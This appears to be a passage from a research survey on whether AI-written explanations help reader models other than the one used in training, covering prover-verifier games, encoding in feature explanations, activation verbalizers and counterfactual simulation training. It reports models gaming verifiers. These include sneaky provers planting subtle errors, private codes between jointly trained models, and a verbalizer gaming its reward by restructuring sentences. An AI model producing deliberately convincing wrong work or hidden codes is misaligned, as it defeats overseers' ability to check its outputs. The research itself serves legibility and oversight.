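A regulator may want its model to check the reasoning as well as use it. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether writers with high first-order transfer utility also produce reasoning that is easier to check. They gave a reader a problem and a complete chain of thought, and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the incorrect chains were the writers' own mistakes, on problems that most of the writers got wrong. The others were correct chains into which Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted an error that changed the final answer.

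The table shows how well the readers told correct texts from wrong ones. The first figure in each cell is for inserted errors and the second is for real errors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reader | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 87% / 79% | 57% / 54% | 65% / 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85% / 70% | 54% / 51% | 65% / 81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% / 50% | 52% / 52% | 56% / 58% |

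In mathematics, a writer's transfer utility predicted Phi-3-Mini's success well. It correlated most strongly with *precision*, the share of flagged texts that really are wrong (0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for real ones). Its correlation with F1, which combines precision with the share of wrong texts the reader catches, was 0.85 for inserted errors and 0.81 for real ones, and was still 0.75 and 0.58 after controlling for length. With GPT-OSS-120B's texts, Phi-3-Mini's F1 was 0.83 for inserted errors but only 0.47 for real ones. With Kimi-K2-Thinking's texts, it was 0.93 and 0.80.

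However, the result depends on the reader. For OLMo-3-7B, the correlation with F1 was 0.84 for inserted errors and 0.14 for real ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlations were −0.61 and 0.38, respectively, but this reader performed at or below chance in mathematics, so its scores are weak evidence about the texts. Its ranking of writers agreed well with Phi-3-Mini's when the task was to finish a solution, but it was still not usable as a checker.

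In logic, transfer utility was only partly linked to how well Phi-3-Mini detected errors. With inserted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms (a correlation of 0.82 with precision) but not with more errors caught (−0.32). With real errors, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.59 with F1, but this almost disappeared after controlling for length.

In science, no positive link survived that control. The researchers attribute this to the readers' lack of the necessary knowledge. A reader can check a line of algebra or a logical step from the page alone, but it needs outside knowledge to check a claim about a chemical reaction. The accuracies in the table support this, since all three readers were close to guessing in science. Phi-3-Mini solved slightly more of the science questions than of the mathematics problems without help (27% against 21%), yet it was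 far better at checking mathematics. Its success at checking therefore depended on whether it could verify the individual steps rather than on how many of the problems it could solve.

Strong writers' mistakes can also be harder for a checker to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them, and found that the checkers detected weak writers' errors more easily. Strong writers' wrong solutions had fewer surface-level errors, such as the self-contradictions common in weak writers' solutions.

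### How able must a reader be?

Early results suggested that only large readers benefit from explanations. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues added explanations to the worked examples in prompts for 40 difficult tasks, and only large models improved. A reader with 1 billion parameters succeeded more recently, but this does not directly contradict the earlier result, because that reader continued a solution to the same problem it had to solve, while the 2022 models had to apply an explanation of one problem to another. The 2022 task is closer to what a regulator's model does when it uses the explanation of one loan decision to predict the next.

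Size also matters when models train on explanations. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. The five models with up to 3 billion parameters scored 0.6 to 7.1 points lower after training on long chains of thought than after training on short ones. The five larger models scored 1.7 to 13.7 points higher with the long ones. The smallest models also learned more from a small teacher's solutions than from a large teacher's. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the necessary subject knowledge.

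These results are about training and do not apply to reading, because a model in training has to learn to produce such text, while a reader only has to use it. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, the small readers did better with the writers that produced long texts.

A reader needs very little ability if the text is complete. Cheng and colleagues gave full chains of thought to four readers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without these texts, the readers solved 16% to 46% of the competition mathematics problems. With them, they came within 0.2 points of the writers' accuracy on average. Because most of the texts state the answer, this mainly shows that small models can find and copy it.

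The reader's ability matters more when the text is incomplete, and how much depends on the task. When readers had to answer at once, their accuracies in competition mathematics were almost identical at every point in the text, because none could fill in the missing steps. On multiple-choice questions that require a lot of knowledge, the better readers were more accurate from the start until near the end. On logic puzzles, all four readers had similarly low accuracy at first and differed only later, when the text had given part of the solution and some readers made better use of it.

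Partial reasoning rarely enables a reader to solve problems that are well beyond it. Li and Goyal selected mathematics problems that a reader solved at most once in eight attempts, and gave it the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On problems this hard for all ten readers tested, no reader succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On problems chosen for each reader separately, success rates were 20% to 35%, but about a fifth of those texts already contained the correct answer. Readers sometimes rejected a correct answer in the text and then reached a wrong one. Partial reasoning helped more with programming, where success rates were 21% to 47% on problems that were hard for all the readers.

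A high benchmark score also does not protect a reader from misleading text. Li and Goyal distracted 15 models with reasoning about another problem. The models recovered about 75% of the time on average, but AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics, recovered only 33% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models, recovered 98% of the time. Training seems to explain part of the difference. Small models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions also recovered less often than those that learned from other teachers, and reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points. Two readers of the same size and similar accuracy can therefore respond very differently to the same flawed explanation.

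## How can an explanation come to fit only one reader?

An explanation fits only one reader when it helps because of something other readers lack, such as a piece of knowledge, a habit of guessing in a certain way, or a convention the reader learned together with the source model. The fit can be accidental, or it can arise because a developer used that reader's score to choose or train the explanations.

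### Knowledge and associations

Suppose the loan model's explanation for a refusal is "The applicant fails rule 12." A reader model that was trained on the bank's lending manual can interpret rule 12 as limiting debt payments to 40% of income, so it can predict how a higher salary would affect the decision. Other readers can infer only that the applicant failed some rule. The explanation is true, and adding a sentence that states the limit would make it useful to all of them.

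A loose association can have the same effect. If the explanation mentions that the applicant lives in Eastfield, a reader whose training data included many stories about unpaid debts there may predict a refusal, while another reader would learn only where the applicant lives.

### Wording and length

An undecided reader may respond to features of a text that are unrelated to its content. Suppose the loan model refuses 70% of the applications in a test, and reader A tends to predict a refusal whenever an explanation is longer than 100 words. Padding every explanation to 120 words would give A an accuracy of 70%, even if the extra words were meaningless. The padding would not improve the accuracy of reader B, which ignores length.

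Hong and Roth's comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini showed that readers differ in how they guess. Wordiness can also distort measures that don't involve a separate reader. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that a correlation-based measure of explanations' faithfulness is highly sensitive to their length.

### Picking the best of many candidates

A developer can also create a misleading score just by choosing among sets of explanations. Suppose 20 prompts produce 20 equally good sets. With any of them, readers A and B each predict 70% of the loan model's decisions correctly, up from 60% without explanations. The developer tests each set on reader A with 100 questions and keeps the one with the highest score.

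A score from 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the 20 scores scatter by chance around the true value of 70%. The highest is on average 1.87 standard errors above that value, at about 78.6%.

| Candidates tested on A | Winner's average score with A | Apparent gain for A (points) | Winner's average score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 10.0 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 15.3 | 70.0% |
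| 20 | 78.6% | 18.6 | 70.0% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 21.5 | 70.0% |

The table assumes that chance errors are independent between candidates and between readers. If the developer tests all candidates on the same questions, the inflation is smaller, because hard questions lower every score. Using more questions also reduces the inflation. With 1,000 questions, the best of 20 candidates scores only 2.7 points too high.

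Nothing about the winner suits reader A in this example, and A's score would fall to 70% on new questions. Now suppose that some of the 20 sets do suit A's quirks, so that A's true accuracy varies between sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, while B's is always 70%. The winner then scores about 80% with A in the first test, 73% with A on new questions, and 70% with B. About 7 of the 10 extra points are luck, and 3 come from a real fit to reader A. A developer who compared only the first score with B's would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the change of reader.

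### Hiding the answer in the choice of words

Training can produce stranger solutions than selection. An early example comes from explanations that highlight parts of an input, such as a few words of a loan application or a few pixels of an image. Some methods produce these highlights by training two networks together. A selector chooses what to highlight, and a predictor gives the answer from the highlighted parts alone.

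*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) applied one such method, L2X, to images of handwritten digits and let it highlight a single pixel per image. The predictor named the correct digit 96% of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit, but the selector had access to the whole image and encoded the digit in the pixel's position. The 784 possible positions were more than enough to encode ten digits. A loan explanation could do the same by highlighting the first word of an application for a refusal and the last word for an approval.

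To fix this, Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator, EVAL-X, separately from the selector. During its training, each pixel is hidden at random half the time. The positions of the visible pixels are therefore unrelated to the digit, and EVAL-X learns to identify it only from the pixels' values. They also built an explanation method, REAL-X, which trains its selector against a predictor of this kind. The table shows how often the digit was identified correctly from the highlighted pixels.

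| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays showing either a normal or an enlarged heart, it fell from 75% to 54%, where guessing gives about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' highlights on 50 X-rays and almost always put REAL-X first.

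The evaluator must not train on the explanations it will judge. Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR, an earlier test that retrains a model on the highlighted inputs, lets that model learn the code. Hase and colleagues trained their T5 reader on text explanations, so in principle it too could have learned a code that a reader new to those explanations would miss.

Later work defined the problem more exactly. According to Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, an explanation *encodes* the answer if the choice of what to show adds information beyond the content shown:

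P(answer | content shown, and that the explainer chose it) ≠ P(answer | content shown)

In one of their examples, an explainer points to a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and to hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is evidence of either illness, but anyone who knows this pattern can infer the diagnosis. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) uses much the same definition.

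A code like height and hair colour works only for a reader that has learned it, but other encodings work for almost everyone. Puli and colleagues describe a film review that calls the reviewer's day "terrible" and the film "not great". An explainer that has understood the review might highlight "terrible", because that word is a stronger sign of a bad review than "not great". Most readers would then predict correctly, although the word does not describe the film. An explainer can also reveal an answer by leaving out the evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that when a method uses the correct answer to choose its highlights, a model can predict better from those highlights than from the whole input. A loan explanation that lists only the reasons for a refusal could similarly make the refusal easier to predict.

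EVAL-X does not catch every encoding. Puli and colleagues show this with three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The answer matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1, and *b* 90% of the time when *c* is 0. An explainer that may show only one bit reads *c* and then shows whichever of the other two matters. Someone who doesn't know this rule and repeats the bit shown will be right 90% of the time, although that bit alone justifies only 70% confidence. Always showing *c* hides nothing about how the explainer chose, but the reader is then right only 50% of the time. EVAL-X therefore gives a higher score to the explanation that conceals *c*. In a loan decision, *c* might be whether the applicant is self-employed, which determines whether savings or salary counts.

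To detect such cases, Puli and colleagues developed a stricter score, STRIPE-X, based on how much the choice itself reveals about the answer once the content is known. They used it to test a large language model's explanations of film reviews, and found that these encoded the answer even when the prompt told the model not to do so.

### Why joint training is riskier

When a source and a reader train together, they can develop a private code, even if neither intends to. Suppose a bank rewards both models whenever the reader predicts a loan decision correctly. By chance, the source uses the word "steady" slightly more often in refusals, and the reader learns to associate it with refusal. The source then gets more reward for using "steady" in refusals, so it uses the word there more often, which strengthens the association. Eventually this reader takes "The applicant has a steady income" to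 mean refusal, while other readers take it to suggest approval.

If the reader is fixed, the loop cannot start, because "steady" keeps the meaning it already had for that reader. The source can only look for wording that the reader already responds to.

Research on simple communication games shows the difference mathematically. In Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener has to reconstruct the object from it. Both learn from the listener's errors, and their shared loss has two parts:

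total loss = information loss + co-adaptation loss

The information loss measures how ambiguous the messages would be even to the best possible listener. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the actual listener falls short of that ideal. To estimate the two parts, Rita and colleagues freeze the speaker and train a new listener from scratch on its messages.

The researchers found that the co-adaptation part overfits: the speaker and listener agree on a convention that works for the objects in training but not for others. When the researchers limited this overfitting, for instance by restarting the listener after every update of the speaker and stopping its training early, the pair developed a more structured language that generalised better. The experiments tested new objects rather than new listeners, so they support the mechanism but do not measure transfer between readers.

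### What a fixed reader still allows

A fixed reader has weaknesses that a source can exploit. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited those of EVAL-X. They had a model classify a film review as positive or negative, then highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. The highlights contained no information about how the model had reached its answer. Yet EVAL-X was right 84% of the time with 10 tokens and 92% with 100, close to the original model's 92.5% with the full review.

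A developer with direct access to EVAL-X could search each review for a word that produces the desired answer. Hsia and colleagues showed that access isn't necessary by training four imitations of EVAL-X from different random starting points and choosing words by majority vote among them. The real EVAL-X then gave the right answer 80% of the time with 10 tokens and 91% with 100. A weakness found in one reader can therefore carry over to its near-copies, which is another reason to include less similar models among the held-out readers.

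REAL-X may show a milder form of the same problem. Its selector trained against a predictor that did not adapt to it, yet its accuracy still fell by 7 points with EVAL-X, so some of its highlights may have suited that one predictor. Any method that rewards a source for a reader's success similarly pushes the source to write for that reader, but if the reader is fixed, the source can only exploit weaknesses the reader already has.

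### Descriptions of a model's internal state

The most detailed evidence of private codes in sentences comes from a method for describing *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. A *verbalizer* describes an activation in words, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone. A closer match earns a higher score. Here the verbalizer is the source model and the reconstructor is its training reader.

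The score doesn't depend on whether the text is readable, and in some early runs it rose while the text was garbled. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore first train both models on ordinary summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They think enough further training would probably lead to hidden codes, but they have not seen any so far. Other models can use at least some of the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, without seeing that model's training data. Both were Claude models, however, so this shows transfer only within one model family.

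In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined whether a high reconstruction score means that the individual claims in a description are true. The score is the similarity between the original and the reconstructed activation, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

score = (similarity − chance similarity) / (1 − chance similarity)

To test a claim, Dingeto replaces it with a false alternative, leaves the rest of the description unchanged and measures how far the score drops. If the score drops by more than a set threshold, the claim is *grounded*, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it, whether or not the claim is true.

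Descriptions from a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84. Yet of 1,517 specific claims in them, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the score at 0.75, while hiding their content words cut it to 0.04. The reconstructor was relying on the gist, so a description of a passage about a royal dynasty could name the wrong king with almost no loss in score.

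The 2% is a lower limit, because the test misses many claims that matter. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The result also depends on the quality of the edits. One model Dingeto tried as an editor made invalid changes in about a third of cases, mostly by rewriting too much, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The editor used for the results made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

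An explanation that passes only because it conveys the gist is inaccurate, but this is not a failure of transfer. If the text still works after paraphrasing, it does not depend on wording that only one reader understands, and another reader would presumably get the same gist from it.

The private codes appeared in a "sandbox" of small models trained on invented stories, in which Dingeto knew every fact. In one version, each story follows a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the object and the activity, so it cannot contain the activity or the ending.

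One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description put her at a market with a mirror and added that she would go on to paint, yet it scored 0.94. The reconstruction depended more on these false details than on her name, which was correct. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing the name lowered it by only 0.01.

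Codes like this developed in all five standard training runs, in which the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's text. In the parts of the descriptions that contained codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on sentences with different phrasing and order, gave nearly the same result, so the codes were not a convention of the template either.

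The obvious fixes did not work. When Dingeto rewarded the released verbalizer for grounded claims, the verbalizer increased its reward by restructuring its sentences, and the separate audit showed no improvement. Using an independent judge of truth to pick the best of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%, because few of the candidates were accurate.

### Training the target model instead

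Dingeto's solution, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model. The developer decides which content must stay readable, such as the name, place and object in each story. During training, simple linear predictors try to read this content from the target's activations, and their errors count towards the target's own loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

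The weight *w* sets how much readability counts. The target learns to store the chosen content in a form that a simple formula can extract. The target and the predictors exchange no text, so they can't develop a code in its wording. They might still adapt to each other in other ways, so Dingeto measured the results with *probes*, new linear readers fitted after training.

In the sandbox, the probes recovered all the chosen content in all five runs, and the target's language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New verbalizers trained on these targets stated the chosen content almost perfectly, and no codes appeared. Replacing the reconstructor changed the score by only about 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 after standard training.

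An auditor could then use the probes to check what a verbalizer writes. Dingeto tried this on 1,200 claims about names, places and objects, and flagged a claim when a probe was more than 90% confident of a different answer. With a standard target, the probes were confident enough to use on only 37% of the claims, and they flagged 27 of the 733 false ones. With RECAP, they were confident enough to use on all 1,200 claims, none of which was false. These figures come from one type of story and a single training run. The probes also cover only the chosen content. Most claims about the activity and the ending were still false, and the probes could not check any of them.

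The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, probes could read 64 chosen words, but only 44% of a new verbalizer's claims about context words were true, up from 6% without RECAP. The verbalizer also still made grounded but false claims. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, compared with 42 without RECAP.

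The probes were more reliable than the text. Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probes ranked a true word above a false one 95% of the time with RECAP and 51% without it (chance is 50%). For words outside the chosen set, RECAP gave no advantage. Most of the effect disappeared after 250 steps of further training without the predictors, but using them in every tenth step preserved much of it.

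A regulator could not add RECAP to a finished loan model, because RECAP has to be part of training. Replacing the training reader with an independent one requires no change to the loan model, and doing so exposed the codes in the sandbox.

### Accidental and optimised fit

An explanation can suit one reader even if nobody used that reader to produce it. Models from the same family learn from similar data, so they are likely to share knowledge and phrasing habits. This would explain why writers built on Qwen models benefited most when Roytburg and colleagues switched to a Qwen reader, even though none had been tuned on that reader. Closely related models also seem to share internal conventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their method transfers well between versions of a model with different final training, though they did not study this carefully.

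An explanation can come to fit only one reader by accident or through optimisation. The fit is optimised when the reader's success influences the explanations, whether through training, selection, or a developer who keeps editing a prompt until the score improves. Only an optimised fit is overfitting in the strict sense, so an explanation that no reader influenced has not overfitted, however badly it transfers. A statistical model overfits when it matches peculiarities of the data used to build it and then does worse on new data. For explanations, the training reader corresponds to the data used to build the model, and held-out readers correspond to the new data.

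The two can also combine. A developer who selects explanations with a reader from the source's own family will tend to keep those that rely on what the two models share, which strengthens an advantage that began by accident. In the loan example, some of the source's explanations might mention "rule 12" while others spell out the debt limit. If the training reader can apply the rule without having it spelled out and does slightly better with short texts, selection will remove the explanations that state the limit, which other readers could have used.

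## Do explanations trained against one reader work for others?

Researchers know little about whether explanations trained against one reader help others, because most of them test the explanations only on the reader used in training. Of six studies from 2024 to 2026 that train explanations or similar texts against a reader, only two report results for a language model of another size or family. In both studies, the texts still helped the new reader on average, but less than half of the benefit of training remained when that reader came from another family.

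In the basic recipe, the source model writes several explanations of one case, the reader uses each of them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose the loan model writes four explanations of a refusal, and the regulator's model predicts the next decision correctly only with the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each reward with the others in its group:

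advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

The first explanation has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so the loan model becomes more likely to write texts like the first. The calculation doesn't account for why the reader succeeded, so a mention of "rule 12" can get the same advantage as a clear statement of the debt limit. If the reader succeeds with all four explanations or fails with all four, every advantage is zero, so the loan model learns only from cases where the choice of text made a difference to this particular reader.

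### Counterfactual simulation training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) is the study closest to the regulator's problem. Hase and Potts train a target model to write chains of thought that let a reader, the *simulator*, predict the target's answer to a related question.

The related questions are either *cue-based* or *generic*. In cue-based pairs, the original question contains a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the related question omits it. A good chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the target's answer if and only if the hint changed that answer. For generic pairs, a language model varies the original question, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about something else of the same kind. All questions have two possible answers.

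Each round of training has four steps:

1. The target answers both questions. It writes one chain of thought for a question with a cue and 16 for a generic question.
2. The simulator predicts the target's answer to the related question, once with the chain of thought and once without it.
3. If no chain of thought led to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the target rewrites it. The copy has up to ten attempts to produce a version with which the simulator predicts correctly.
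4. The target trains on the successful texts as examples to imitate and on the failed ones as examples to avoid.

For a pair of texts, the quantity that training reduces is roughly

loss = −R × [log p(good text) + 0.4 × log(1 − p(bad text))]

where p is the probability that the target assigns to a text together with its answer. The weight R is 5 when the chain of thought changed the simulator's prediction, for better or worse, so these cases count the most. The researchers run up to six rounds.

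The instructions for rewriting a text about a cue explicitly tell the rewriter to argue for the answer that the target gives without the cue, and then say that the cue changes it. In one example, a man starts a fire in a restaurant toilet so that he can leave without paying, and the question asks why he is guilty of arson. The prompt says that the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky favours answer B. Before training, Qwen3-235B-A22B defended B on legal grounds. After training, it argued for A and then said that it would defer to Sapolsky, so any reader can predict that it would answer A without the cue. The training discourages hiding the deference, but not the deference itself.

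Because a cue changes only a minority of answers, a simulator could be right most of the time by never suspecting one. Hase and Potts therefore score the cue-based tests with the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, so a simulator that never flags one scores 0. With gpt-oss-120b as the target, training raised the G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets.

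On generic questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and part of that came from changes in the target's answers. On two of four datasets, the simulator improved even without the chain of thought, so the target had become easier to predict. On the other two, the advantage of seeing the chain of thought grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

A likely reason for the small gains is that the target has no information about which feature of the question will change. When the researchers put the cue into the related question instead of the original, the target had to pick which of several cues to comment on, and its comments were useless when it picked the wrong one.

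### Which simulator scored the trained models?

Hase and Potts tested the trained models on cues and datasets left out of training. On MMLU questions with new cues, the G-mean reached 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone, which also lengthened the chains of thought from 137 words to 187. They also trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on MMLU questions with cues and tested it on questions from three other sources. Its G-mean rose from 55% to 90% on school science, from 36% to 64% on everyday ethics and from 25% to 72% on medical exams. Training worked badly for cues that point against an answer, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect, where the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%.

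These tests all change the question but keep the same reader. Hase and Potts compare simulators only as training readers, using Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, and a DeepSeek-V3 that reasons before it predicts. All three worked well when the method included rewriting. With reinforcement learning alone, the reasoning version worked best and the others gave weak results. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular simulator, but this doesn't show that texts trained with DeepSeek would help Qwen. Neither the main results nor the additional experiments use an unseen simulator to score a trained model.

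This does not show how much of the 35 points or of the 2 points another reader would get. Most of the cue-based gain would probably carry over, because a statement like "I will defer to his judgment" means the same to any competent reader.

The gain on generic questions is less likely to carry over to other simulators. Hase and Potts kept only generic questions on which the target and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the chain of thought. Another simulator might agree with the target on many of these questions and predict its answers well without the chain of thought. The ten attempts at rewriting also make the result depend on the simulator. A version that passes on the eighth attempt may be clearer than the first seven, or it may just contain a phrase that this simulator happens to interpret correctly.

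One published example shows how hard it is to tell whether an explanation would work for another reader. A parent says that he no longer takes his son camping because the boy knows how to swim, and the target rejects this as a reason. It also rejects the opposite reason, that the boy cannot swim, but the simulator failed to predict this second rejection before training. After training, the chain of thought included the remark that "lacking that skill would not be a prerequisite for attending", and the simulator predicted correctly. The remark is muddled, though it presumably means that a child can go camping without being able to swim. A different reader might have understood it just as well or been confused by it.

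### Provers and verifiers

In earlier work, the reader checks a solution instead of predicting a target. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed a problem they had seen at OpenAI. When they trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution made more mistakes with these than with the untrained model's.

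Their remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a small one, the *verifier*, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the helpful role and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky role. In the version that worked best, a solution that is less convincing than average gets a reward of −1. A more convincing one gets the verifier's score as its reward, but the score is made negative if the helpful prover's solution is wrong or the sneaky prover's is correct.

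Each round starts with fresh copies of both models, and only the solutions from earlier rounds carry over. The new verifier learns from these to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the prover then trains against this fixed verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became smaller over the rounds. In a late example, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and share the cost, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. Every other step is sound, and the verifier gave the solution a high score.

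Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. In early rounds, the prover eventually got fewer than 20% of the problems right while its solutions became more convincing to the verifier. This is direct evidence that a source can learn to exploit a fixed reader if the reward depends only on convincing that reader.

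The main check with held-out readers used people, who are very different from a small language model. In about 16,000 judgements under the same time limit, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, the solutions were only as easy to judge as the starting model's had been, so the game kept them from becoming harder to judge while the prover learned to solve more problems.

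A smaller pilot study suggests that deception transfers too, since people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may just have become tired of the task. GPT-4 also rated short portions of the solutions, and its ratings improved for most of a sneaky solution but stayed poor for the worst part. These ratings show how subtle the errors were, but not whether another small verifier could tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones.

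The verifier's size strongly affected the results. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were again hard to read. The researchers note that better settings might have fixed both problems.

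### Separating the answer from the explanation

Training with the game lowers the prover's accuracy, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To reduce this loss, they divide the work between two models. They train a *solver* only for correct answers and then keep it fixed. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work into a form the verifier can check.

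The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier of a correct answer and a penalty for convincing it of an incorrect one. A sneaky translator again presents wrong answers as correct, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B as solver and translator, Qwen2-1.5B as verifier, and two rounds of training. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The tax had therefore disappeared, but the comparison with the ordinary prover favors the new method because that prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of its low accuracy.

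There is less evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sample texts became shorter and better structured, but they were not tested with people, and the reported results use only the kind of verifier used in training. A smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, led to little improvement in a preliminary run.

Kim and Lee call a translator *faithful* if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker condition than describing how the solver reached it. Separating the translator from the solver still helps with checking solutions, because if a text suits only one reader, a developer can train a new translator for the next reader without changing the solver.

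### Reasoning that another model can continue

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward a model for reasoning that another model can complete. Their source, Qwen2.5-7B, solves a mathematics problem. They cut its text at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a fixed reader, Qwen2.5-3B, continues from there. Leaving aside a small term for correct formatting,

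reward = 0.1 × (source's answer is right) + 1 × (reader's answer is right)

They compare this with training on the source's own answers alone. The table shows the source's accuracy on single attempts and when its most common answer out of 64 is used.

| Benchmark | Single, own answers only | Single, with reader | Most common of 64, own answers only | Most common of 64, with reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
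| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a 3.6-point improvement on MATH-500 with 64 answers, but in the results the improvement is 2.0 points with 64 answers and 3.6 points with 16. AIME has 30 problems and AMC has 40, so the differences on those benchmarks amount to one or two problems.

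These figures show that the reward made the source a slightly better and more consistent problem solver, but they don't measure how useful its reasoning is to other models. To test that, Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B continue texts cut at various points. It succeeded more often with texts from the source trained with the reader than with texts from the source trained on its own answers. But Qwen2.5-3B had provided the reward for the first source and had no part in training the second, so the result doesn't show whether the first source's reasoning is easier to continue in general or just suits Qwen2.5-3B.

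Late in training, the accuracy of the source trained on its own answers stayed about the same, but Qwen2.5-3B became less able to complete the source's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues had seen something similar with human readers. Training only for correct answers can apparently make a text less useful to others.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the training with other readers and tested the source on MATH-500 each time.

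| Reader that gave the reward | Source's accuracy | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.0% | 82.0% |

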